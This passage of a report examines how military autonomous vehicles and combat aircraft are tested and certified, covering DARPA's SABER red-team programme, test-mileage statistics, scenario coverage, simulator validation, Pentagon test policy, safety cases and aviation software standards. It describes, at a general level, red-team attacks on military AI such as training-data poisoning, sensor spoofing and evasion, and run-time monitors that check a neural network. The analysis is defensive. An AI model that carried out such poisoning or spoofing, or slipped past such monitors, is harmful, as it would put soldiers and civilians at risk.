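Nobody outside the armed forces can say how often such attacks would work on fielded military AI, and the armed forces may not know either. DARPA's *SABER*, a web page about the agency's programme for attacking its own side's systems, says that researchers have not practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks remain "largely unknown". DARPA also says elsewhere that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control over the data and access to the model. Results obtained that way could overstate the danger, but they could also understate it, because laboratory tests leave out most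 of the ways an enemy could reach the system.

The SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) pays for a red team, a group that plays the enemy. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the AI model. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the training data. The plan is to spend nine months on exercises with uncrewed ground vehicles and then repeat them with drones.

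DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes exercises that will each last at least seven days. A red team will attack the system with different amounts of information about it, from full access to almost none, which should help to separate what a well-informed enemy could do from what a typical one could. The red team will have to consider several sensors at once, since fooling a camera may achieve little if the lidar still detects the obstacle. It will also try poisoning the training data. The programme does not include making the systems more robust, but the red team will pass on what it learns.

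DARPA does not appear to have published any results, and some of the work has only recently begun. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems in February. Kitware (2026), a software company leading the work on physical attacks, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. If that contract runs the full two years, it will end in about May 2028, only a few months before the Army's deadline for fielding autonomous combat vehicles faster. Participants in the exercises need a SECRET clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication, so the failure rates may never become public.

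## Test mileage, scenarios and simulation as evidence of safety

Before a robotaxi company deploys driverless cars, it drives test miles, puts the software through a list of difficult situations, and repeats those situations thousands of times in simulation. An armed force can do the same with a jet or an armoured vehicle. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how often the software changes and how closely the tests resemble combat.

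### How many miles without an accident

Suppose a car has a chance p of a fatal accident in any given mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance that it drives n miles without a fatal accident is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a tester sees no accidents in n miles, high values of p become hard to believe. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which rules out any p that would produce an accident-free run of that length less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the number of accident-free miles needed to show that the rate is no higher than p:

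n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied an equivalent formula to American road deaths. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p is 0.0000000109 and n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies, and even then the test would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. To measure the death rate to within 20%, a company would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough to release. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be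 enough to show that the cars' injury rate is probably no higher than that of human drivers.

### Waymo's record

Ten years later, Waymo has almost driven that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The miles don't meet RAND's condition, because Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

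The results on injuries are much stronger. Waymo cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%.

The human figures come from police crash records and mileage data for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too little for a comparison, and gives more weight to the districts where they drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to police. It doesn't adjust the human rate for serious injuries, so that comparison is, if anything, biased against Waymo.

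The comparison also does not adjust for the time of day or cover much snow, and the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Hawkins reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates considered an earlier edition of the data incomplete. Waymo itself publishes the comparison, although outsiders can recalculate it from public crash reports. But the human injury rate would have to be more than five times too high to cancel out the 82% reduction, and none of these problems looks nearly that large.

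Less of Waymo's safety benefit would carry over to open country. Almost half of the reduction in injury crashes came from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 and human drivers would have had about 404. Much of that reduction probably comes from watching every approach and never running a red light, which would not help a tracked vehicle judge a muddy slope.

### The same sums for jets and armoured vehicles

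Air forces usually count serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours. Suppose the US Air Force wanted to show that an uncrewed jet has at most one. With p at 1/100,000, it would need about 300,000 accident-free hours. A fleet of 500 jets, each flying 200 hours a year, would take three years, all on the same version of the software. Every accident along the way makes the test longer:

| Accidents during the test | Flight hours needed | Years for 500 jets | Equivalent for road deaths |
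|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 3.0 | 275 million miles |
| 1 | 474,000 | 4.7 | 435 million miles |
| 2 | 630,000 | 6.3 | 578 million miles |
| 3 | 775,000 | 7.8 | 711 million miles |

Even a jet twice as safe as required would probably have an accident in the first three years. At half an accident per 100,000 hours, the chance of none in 300,000 hours is e^(−1.5), or 22%.

The Air Force is also far from having 500 such jets. It sent four CCAs to its Emerald Flag exercise. If those four each flew 200 hours without an accident, the 800 hours would show only that the accident rate was probably no higher than one per 267 hours, which is 375 times the target.

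Ground vehicles have a similar problem. To show that its vehicles have at most one serious accident per 100,000 miles, the Army would need to drive them 300,000 miles without one. That would take 100 vehicles three years if each drove 1,000 miles a year. The third experiment in DARPA's RACER programme, one of the larger off-road trials with published distances, covered 246 miles.

There is a good argument that an uncrewed jet doesn't need to be as safe as a crewed one, because no pilot dies when it crashes. If the Air Force accepted ten accidents per 100,000 hours, it would need only 30,000 hours without an accident to show that the jet met that standard, and 500 jets could fly those hours in under four months. That standard might suit a jet over an empty test range, but it is harder to defend for a vehicle that drives among infantry, since the people it is most likely to hurt are outside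 it.

### Software updates and peacetime flying

The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout the test, but each version of the software has its own p. If the Air Force updated the jets every month, the 300,000 hours would be spread over 36 versions, with about 8,300 hours each. Judged only on its own 8,300 accident-free hours, a version could have as many as 36 accidents per 100,000 hours. With overnight updates, which Shield AI hopes the Air Force will eventually make, each version would have about 270 hours.

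Some of the old evidence still applies after an update, as it does after a swap of mission software, so a tester could give the old hours partial credit:

effective hours = new hours + w × old hours

Here w is a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the old evidence still applies. With 290,000 old hours and 10,000 new ones, a w of 0.9 gives 271,000 effective hours and a w of 0.5 gives 155,000. Engineers can't determine w from flight data, so they have to judge it from what the update could affect. This is very hard for a neural network, because retraining it to fix one manoeuvre can change others. Engineers rewrote flight-critical code on the X-62A almost daily, so adding up its flight hours would not have made sense.

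Waymo also combines miles driven by many software versions, which is reasonable for measuring how its cars have affected crashes so far. It uses a separate process to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

Peacetime hours are also a poor sample of combat. Suppose a jet has 0.5 accidents per 100,000 hours in ordinary flight and 100 in violent manoeuvres near the ground, which make up a thousandth of its peacetime flying. Its overall rate is then 0.6, well within the target. If those manoeuvres make up 30% of its flying in a war, the rate rises to about 30, even without an enemy looking for weaknesses in the software. The peacetime figure is still useful to a base commander or to people who live under the flight path, because the jet will do most of its flying in peacetime.

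### Breaking a domain into scenarios

A million miles on an empty highway test the same few situations again and again. Scenario testing avoids this by choosing the situations in advance. Engineers start from the operational design domain, list the conditions that vary within it, and divide each condition into a few values. For a tracked vehicle, the list might look like this:

| Condition | Values |
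|---|---|
| Ground | Firm, soft, mud, snow, rubble |
| Slope | Flat, gentle, moderate, steep |
| Light | Day, dusk, night |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snowfall |
| Dust | None, thin, thick |
| Nearest person | None, walking, kneeling, lying down |
| Satellite navigation | Working, jammed, spoofed |
| Radio link | Working, intermittent, lost |

Multiplying the numbers of values gives 25,920 combinations. One vehicle driving day and night would need almost three years to test them all at an hour each.

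Combinatorial testing reduces the number. It is one of the techniques listed in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In its simplest form, testers make sure that every pair of values occurs together at least once, for example mud with night, or a lost link with a person lying down. The eight conditions have 366 such pairs, and one run covers 28 of them, so two or three dozen well-chosen runs could cover them all. The measure of coverage is:

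coverage = pairs tested / pairs that exist

A set of test runs can score 100% for covering pairs of conditions and still miss a fault that needs three at once. For example, the vehicle might fail to notice a soldier only when the soldier is lying down, at dusk and in thin dust, and the runs may never combine all three.

A car company can also estimate how much its list leaves out. It sorts the encounters in its driving logs into types and counts the types that it has seen exactly once:

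chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ types seen once / total encounters

If 50 types of encounter occur only once each among 100,000 logged encounters, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is about 0.05%. This estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, works because future traffic resembles past traffic. It fails against an opponent, who can invent a new type of encounter because it isn't in the logs.

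A new enemy countermeasure can also lower a coverage score. Suppose the tracked vehicle has covered all 366 pairs, and then the enemy starts using decoys, netting and printed patterns. The testers add a ninth condition with four values (decoys, netting, printed patterns and none), which raises the number of pairs to 482. The earlier runs cover only 395 of these, because they all took place without countermeasures. Coverage falls from 100% to 82%, although neither the vehicle nor the tests have changed. The missing 18% are the pairs that include a countermeasure, and the enemy will choose from these.

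Developers can also make a score misleading by tuning the software to tests they know. The manual therefore requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. The set must include examples unlike the training data and is supposed to grow over time. The rule is sound and would improve many civilian tests too, but the hidden set can still contain only what the testers have thought of.

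### Checking a simulator against the real machine

Testing a scenario once does not show how often the software fails in it. By the zero-failure formula, showing a failure rate below 1% in one scenario takes about 300 runs without a failure, so 25 scenarios would take about 7,500. Only a simulator can do that many at a reasonable cost, and the reliability of the results depends on how accurately it reproduces real conditions.

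To validate a simulator, engineers give the real machine and the simulated one the same commands and compare the results. They should decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept for a particular use, and rely on the simulator only within the range of conditions they compared. Suppose the simulator predicts that a jet will lose 300 feet while pulling out of a dive, but in ten real flights the jet loses between 315 and 365. If the simulated jet clears a ridge by 50 feet, the real one might hit the ridge 15 feet below the top. Engineers can then correct the simulator or require more clearance.

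The comparison is easiest for how the aircraft or vehicle moves. It is harder for sensors, because a simulator has to reproduce how dust scatters lidar pulses or how a radar echo fades among hills. It is hardest for the enemy's tactics. Engineers can check a simulated missile against intelligence about a real one, but they have no recording of tactics the enemy hasn't used yet.

Reinforcement learning makes simulator errors more serious. If the simulator underestimates drag in very tight turns, those turns will earn more reward than they should, and the agent will learn to make many of them. The agent therefore tends to fly where the simulator's errors most favour it, and an average error measured over ordinary flight will understate the problem. One remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers randomly vary the drag, weight and delays during training so that the agent can't depend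 on exact values.

Live flights are still needed to find the remaining differences between the simulator and real flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes 12 flights of the X-62A in December 2022 in which agents trained in simulation flew the real jet against simulated opponents. An official on the project called such flights critical for checking these differences. They are also an efficient way to correct both agents and simulators. The team could change an agent after a flight and fly the new one within hours, because the jet's safety trips did not depend on the agent.

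Car companies can also replay real accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and substituted its software for each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Armies could do the same with rollovers and training accidents, which they usually investigate in detail. A combat loss is much harder to replay, because the enemy would have acted differently against a different vehicle.

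### The Navy's live drones and simulated fighters

In a US Navy demonstration in December 2025, two BQM-177A target drones flew under Hivemind's control against simulated enemies. Military testers call this kind of test live, virtual and constructive. Live participants are real people and machines, virtual ones are usually people in simulators, and constructive ones exist only in software.

The virtual F/A-18 assigned the drones areas to defend, and they responded when the simulated enemies tried to enter. Southern Maryland News Net reports that an earlier demonstration in August had checked the control laws and basic autonomous behaviour, and that the whole effort took 16 months. A Navy official said it was the first time her team had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the visual range of its remote-control operator.

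The demonstration was real evidence about everything aboard the drones, because Hivemind had to run on their computers in real time, fly through real wind and handle any delays from the data links. The enemy aircraft could also make manoeuvres that would be dangerous with people in them, such as turning across a drone's nose at close range.

The event was much weaker evidence about combat. The drones could not have detected the enemy with a radar or a camera, because nothing was there to detect. The enemy's positions must have reached them as data, which are usually far cleaner than what a sensor provides. That account and *AI-enabled autonomy demonstration conducted by U.S. Navy for Collaborative Combat Aircraft effort* (Taylor, 2026) both rely on the Navy for their information, and neither gives the number of runs or how often the drones kept the intruders out. Without those numbers, the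 event shows that the method works but not how well the software performs.

Cheap stand-in aircraft surely speed up testing, as the Navy argues. But a stand-in such as the BQM-177A turns, accelerates and carries sensors differently from a future combat aircraft, so results about tactics will carry over only in part. The X-62A partly avoids this problem because it can imitate other aircraft, including the MQ-20, an uncrewed jet.

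### Tools that car companies lack

Military testers could fairly object that they never planned to rely on mileage. Armed forces had methods for testing weapons against opponents long before robotaxis existed, and some of these suit autonomy better than any the car industry has.

On an instrumented range, tracking equipment records every participant's position independently of the vehicle under test. If the vehicle passed within a metre of a soldier without detecting them, the range data will show it. On a public road, a company often has only data from the car's own sensors. Testers can also jam satellite signals on a range, but they need permission because the jamming can affect nearby airliners and phones.

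Red teams look for the worst case directly, whereas test miles measure an average. DoD Manual 5000.101 requires realistic tests of survivability to include attempts to poison the training data, evade the software and extract information from it. A red team that finds nothing proves little by itself, but two independent teams can provide an estimate of what remains. Software engineers sometimes borrow a formula that biologists use to count fish:

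total weaknesses ≈ (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

If one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. The estimate is still more useful than a list of 16 weaknesses with no indication of how many are missing.

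Statistical test design lets testers learn more from a small number of runs. Suppose they have 16 runs to learn how dust, darkness, slope and jamming each affect a vehicle. If they change one condition at a time, they must divide the runs among five set-ups, with about three runs in each. If they instead try all 16 combinations once, each condition is present in eight runs and absent in eight, so they can use all 16 runs to estimate each effect. The uncertainty in each estimate is more than a third smaller, and the testers also learn whether dust matters more in the dark.

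These tools address much of the criticism of mileage as evidence of safety, but they cannot create a rare event often enough to measure its rate, and a red team can only try what its members think of. They also need skilled testers with time to use them.

### What the Pentagon asks of testers

American guidance on testing autonomy is fairly new. It distinguishes developmental testing, in which engineers look for faults while they build a system, from operational testing, in which ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense published two guidebooks on overlapping subjects in 2025, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September.

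The summary of the September guidebook warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete or untestable, and that black-box software, whose inner workings testers can't follow, has "unknown performance in untested scenarios". It also notes that responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester. The recommended methods include mixed live and simulated tests, adversarial tests, stand-in vehicles and automated searches for conditions in which performance breaks down. The advice is sensible, but programme managers can ignore it because the guidebook is not a directive.

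The December 2024 manual on operational testing is binding. Besides the hidden test data and the attacks, it requires a strategy for testing the system after it enters service, including criteria for when to run new tests. Testers must also validate the simulated part of any mixed test, especially how faithfully it represents the system and its surroundings. If these rules work as intended, a new enemy tactic will lead to new tests. But an enemy who adapts every few weeks could trigger new tests faster than testers can finish them.

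The manual also does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, the method that produced the AlphaDogfight agents. It focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, because test methods for it are the most mature. It therefore covers a tank's obstacle detector but not the most novel part of an air combat agent. The Pentagon plans to extend the manual when better methods exist. Until then, testers of such agents have less guidance on the part where they need it most.

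In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon and the military services rewrite their test policies to involve testers early and to test repeatedly during development, using digital twins (detailed simulations that engineers keep matched to the real system). The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

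### Cuts to the operational test office

The services run most operational tests themselves. Since the 1980s, a separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has overseen those tests and told Congress whether major weapons work. The office's independence matters because the services and companies running a programme usually want it to pass.

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said redundant and non-essential work was slowing weapons delivery. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the order cut the civilian workforce from 126 positions, 106 of them filled, to 30. The number had risen to 45 by September 2025, according to Military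 Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, after several years between 237 and 266. Some programmes left for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests or cancellation, so not all of the drop is a loss of oversight. The office's limited coverage of the "middle tier", a fast route for prototypes and early fielding, is a bigger concern. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Its staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires.

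GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff had to take on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The office lost expertise in electronic warfare, which especially matters for autonomous vehicles because jamming is among the most likely ways for an enemy to stop them. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but according to Military Times, it did not identify a weapon in which this had already happened.

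Hegseth made a serious argument for going faster in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops may die without an adequate drone while they wait years for a perfect one, and Ukraine has benefited from sending rough designs to the front and improving them there. As with fast retraining, the argument is much stronger for expendable drones than for heavy vehicles or armed jets.

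Outsiders now find it harder to judge test results for themselves. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, August 2026) reported that the Pentagon's testing office had removed all its public reports from its website, including some that had been there for years, and now required a Defense Department access card to read them. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses. This worry is reasonable for autonomous weapons, because one published flaw could help an enemy defeat every vehicle with the same software. But the office could have withheld the sensitive details and kept the rest online, and the law requires it to publish the annual reports it sends to Congress.

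## Safety cases and certification standards

Car companies increasingly write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has to explain why the evidence is enough for that use, because a result such as three hundred test runs without an accident doesn't show on its own that a vehicle is safe. Most armed forces rely on older procedures, in which engineers rate each hazard and a named official accepts the risk that remains.

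### What the car standards cover

ISO 26262 deals with faults in a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S, from 1 to 3), exposure (E, from 1 to 4, for how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) and controllability (C, from 1 to 3, where 3 means that people could hardly ever prevent the harm). The ratings give an integrity level from A to D, and D demands the most rigorous engineering. The standard uses a lookup table, but it amounts to a sum:

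S + E + C = 7 for level A, 8 for B, 9 for C, 10 for D

If a tracked vehicle's steering failed in a narrow cleared lane through a minefield, the result could be fatal (S = 3) and nobody could prevent it (C = 3). In peacetime the vehicle almost never drives through minefields, so exposure is low (E = 1), the total is 7 and the steering needs only level A. In a war with minefields on every front, E could be 4 and the steering would need level D. A developer who borrows the standard for armour should therefore rate exposure for the war the army expects, even though this makes development more expensive.

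ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though every part works as designed. For example, a camera facing a low sun may miss a white lorry. Engineers search for such triggering conditions, fix the ones they can, and try to show that few remain undiscovered. The standard includes foreseeable misuse by ordinary users but leaves cyberattacks to other standards. It is the car standard most relevant to smoke and decoys, but an enemy, unlike road users, searches for undiscovered hazards in order to exploit them.

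UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers products that operate without human supervision, including driverless cars. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and it lists many subjects that the case should address. It sets no maximum crash rate, so much depends on how well the safety case is argued.

The United Nations has now adopted much the same approach. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules apply from SAE Level 3 upwards. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show, with a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence, that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They must also record safety data and report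 on how the vehicles perform in service. Session records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, show that the drafts rely more on these documents and reports than on pass/fail tests.

The "competent and careful" driver is a loose standard. An amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, without presuming any one approach to be better. How strict the standard is in practice will depend largely on how rigorously assessors question those explanations.

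The rules include a binding regulation for the EU, Japan and other countries that belong to a 1958 agreement. There is also a template that the United States, China and Canada can each choose whether to write into their own law. The binding regulation can't take effect before late January 2027, because a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object. More than a fifth of them would have to object to block it. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for the binding version.

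Armies usually exempt combat vehicles from civilian vehicle approval. The civilian rules may still influence these vehicles indirectly, because a company that has built a safety case for its trucks can adapt it and offer it to an army.

### A safety case for a robotaxi, rewritten for combat

A small piece of a robotaxi's safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** the car gives way to pedestrians on wet streets at night, at speeds up to 30 mph.
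- **Argument:** it detects them further away than the distance it needs to stop.
- **Evidence:** it stops within 30 metres on a wet track, and in 300 night runs it detected a walking dummy at 45 metres or more every time.

By the zero-failure formula, 300 runs without a miss show that the failure rate is probably below 1%. An assessor would ask whether 1% is low enough and whether the tests included dummies in dark clothes. The claim and the argument apply almost word for word to a robotic tank, but the evidence does not, because soldiers lie down and the tank stops differently in mud.

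Claims like this one support a top claim about the whole vehicle. For the robotaxi, the top claim might be "The car, running software version 12, is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver when carrying passengers in the city centre at up to 35 mph with no snow."

The safety case for a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) would have to claim something like: "Running version 4 of the flight software and version 9 of the mission software, the jet flies patrol and intercept missions from the listed bases, facing the jamming and missiles described in the March threat assessment. Under these conditions, the risk to people on the ground and in other aircraft is no higher than the named official has accepted, and the jet completes at least 80% of its missions."

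A safety case for a tank could include this claim: "With software version 6, the tank drives across country with infantry within 20 metres, facing the mines, smoke and jamming described in the March threat assessment. The risk to soldiers and civilians nearby is no higher than the named official has accepted, and the tank reaches its position on at least 80% of its moves." Firing the gun needs a separate claim.

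The threat assessment has a date because the claim can stop being valid even if the vehicle doesn't change. If the enemy fields a new jammer in April, the March assessment is out of date, and somebody has to check which arguments depended on it. The comparison with humans is also weaker. Armies have accident records for their tank crews, but air forces have little data on how human pilots would perform in the missions planned for CCAs.

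| Sub-claim | Robotaxi | CCA | Robotic tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broken part does not cause a crash | Engineers disable parts and watch the result | Survives, with battle damage added | Survives, with battle damage added |
| The software handles the situations in its ODD | Scenario tests, simulation and mileage | Survives for takeoff, navigation and landing, but not for tactics | Survives for peacetime tracks, but not for ground that an enemy has prepared |
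| If it can't continue, the vehicle stops safely | Tests of pulling over | Fails, because the jet can't stop in the air | Survives in training; stopping under fire may be the worst choice |
| Outsiders can't take control of it | Attacks by hired hackers | Survives in form, against much stronger attackers | The same as for the CCA |
| The maker finds and fixes problems in service | Data from every car | Survives in peacetime; a jet that is shot down returns no data | Survives in peacetime; radio silence delays the data |

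The sub-claim about broken parts carries over best and the one about stopping safely carries over worst. Parts such as bearings wear out in much the same way in military and civilian vehicles.

### Severity, probability and who accepts the risk

American military programmes rate hazards under a standard called MIL-STD-882E. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, reproduce its categories. A catastrophic accident is one that kills or permanently disables somebody, does irreversible and significant environmental damage, or costs at least $10 million. Critical accidents cost from $1 million up to $10 million or cause permanent partial disability, and marginal and negligible ones do less harm. Engineers combine the severity with the probability over the life of one item:

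| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the Pentagon's long-standing rules, a programme manager may accept low and medium risks. A serious risk needs approval from the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and a high risk needs approval from the service's top acquisition official. A representative of the troops who will use the equipment must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. In late 2025, the Pentagon began replacing programme executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives".

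Suppose a CCA flies 4,000 hours in its life and just meets the target of one serious accident per 100,000 hours. Its lifetime chance of such an accident is about 4%, and an appendix to the standard suggests treating 1–10% as "probable". If the jet costs more than $10 million, losing it counts as catastrophic even if it crashes in an empty desert, so the risk is rated high. Programmes rate each cause separately, but a cause responsible for only a tenth of the accidents would still be rated high risk, because its probability would be 0.4%, which is "occasional".

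The matrix puts the loss of an expensive uncrewed jet in the same category as the death of a soldier. That makes sense for budgeting, but the official who signs off learns very little from it about who is in danger. A programme could fix this by rating harm to people and loss of equipment separately.

### Airworthiness and software levels

Military aircraft also need an airworthiness approval. The American handbook MIL-HDBK-516C lists the criteria for it, which cover structures, engines, flight controls, software and other areas. Officials pick the criteria that apply to an aircraft and agree with its maker how to show that it meets each one. If the aircraft fails one, they rate the resulting risk with the same matrix, and the right authority can accept it.

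Airworthiness in this sense means that a particular configuration of an aircraft can take off, fly and land safely within approved limits. It does not cover whether the aircraft can win a fight. Each software update changes the configuration, so officials have to decide whether the approval still applies, which makes frequent updates awkward. Armoured vehicles have no equivalent handbook. The US Army relies on MIL-STD-882E and on a safety release, which its test command issues before soldiers use a vehicle in a trial.

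Military programmes often borrow a civilian standard, DO-178C, for aircraft software. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Catastrophic faults in civil avionics must occur no more than about once per billion flight hours, a figure that Hobbs and Li also cite. Testing alone can't demonstrate that rate, because the zero-failure formula requires three billion flight hours without such a fault. A fleet of 500 jets, each flying 200 hours a year, would need 30,000 years to fly that many. DO-178C instead controls how engineers write and check the software.

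Traceability is central to certification. Engineers break each requirement down into smaller ones until each corresponds to particular lines of code, and each line must trace back to a requirement. If the requirement is to stay at least 500 feet from the lead aircraft, a reviewer can find the line that compares the distance with 500. Engineers must justify or remove any line that doesn't trace to a requirement, because it may do something nobody asked for.

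### Why a neural network fits badly

A small neural network might have 12 inputs, two inner layers of 256 nodes each, and four outputs for the flight controls. It has

12 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 4 = 69,632 weights

Training sets all 69,632 weights together. No weight is dedicated to the 500-foot rule, and nearly every weight affects how the jet responds to a nearby aircraft and to everything else. A reviewer can read every weight and learn almost nothing about whether the jet will keep its distance. It is also impossible to identify a weight that serves no requirement and delete it.

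The standard's coverage tests also lose their value for neural networks. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. But the program for a neural network is a short loop that multiplies and adds, and a single input runs practically all of it, so the tests could achieve full statement coverage while leaving almost all of the network's behaviour untested.

*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), by a joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE, explains why engineers can't reliably apply existing aviation standards to AI. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) adds that engineers have no broadly accepted way to determine how often a machine-learning component will fail.

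Air forces license fighter pilots on the basis of training and check flights, even though a pilot's brain has no traceable requirements. One could therefore argue that traceability is only a means to an end, and that a neural network could also be certified by testing. However, examiners have long experience of how pilots fail, and a pilot who lands well in ten kinds of weather can usually manage an eleventh. A network may not, so its tests have to cover much more.

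Designers usually get around this problem by relying less on the network. Fenn and colleagues describe designs in which a simple monitor meets Level A and the complex function it checks meets only Level C, which is the idea behind run-time assurance. They warn that checking whether an output is within range may not show that it is safe, and that a monitor sophisticated enough to show this may itself be hard to verify.

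### New standards for machine learning in aviation

The committee's standard, meant to supply the missing rules, is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It shifts the required evidence from the code to the learning process. Engineers would set requirements for the network's performance and training data, then show that the finished network meets them.

The draft first issue described in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only supervised learning, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. Engineers can't use it for functions that need an assurance level stricter than C. It excludes cybersecurity and human factors, and leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue. The first issue could therefore apply to a network that recognises runways, but not to an agent that learned to dogfight by trial and error. The Pentagon's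 manual on testing AI has the same gap.

The standard is also late. The committee, formed in 2019, received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish by June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. An older page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026, which now looks more realistic.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is further ahead on reinforcement learning, though only in guidance. Its published guidance covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. A draft of the next issue (EASA, 2026) adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. Separately, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial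 Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to the different areas of aviation.

EASA has no authority over military aircraft, but air forces often borrow civil standards because their suppliers already know them. An air force that wants to approve a learned combat agent today has no finished standard to borrow.

### A hazard analysis of a neural-network wingman

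Engineers can still work out what a network must never be allowed to do. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) did this in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* for a planned test in which a neural network would fly a jet into formation with a crewed one. Their method treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. It starts with unacceptable losses, lists the hazards that could lead to them, and turns each hazard into a design constraint.

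The team named five losses: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and mission failure. The last column below is this report's addition to their analysis and considers what would change for a CCA in combat.

| Hazard | Constraint | In combat |
|---|---|---|
| Too close to another aircraft or the ground | Keep the minimum separation | The other aircraft may be trying to get close |
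| Loss of control | Stay in control | Battle damage changes how the jet handles |
| Leaving the allowed airspace | Stay inside it | Spoofing could draw the jet across a border |
| Too violent a manoeuvre | Stay within the limits of the pilot and the airframe | With nobody aboard, only the airframe's limits matter |
| Losing test data | Store it until someone can download it | The enemy could recover the data from a wreck |
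| Not carrying out the plan | Carry it out | May conflict with any of the other constraints |

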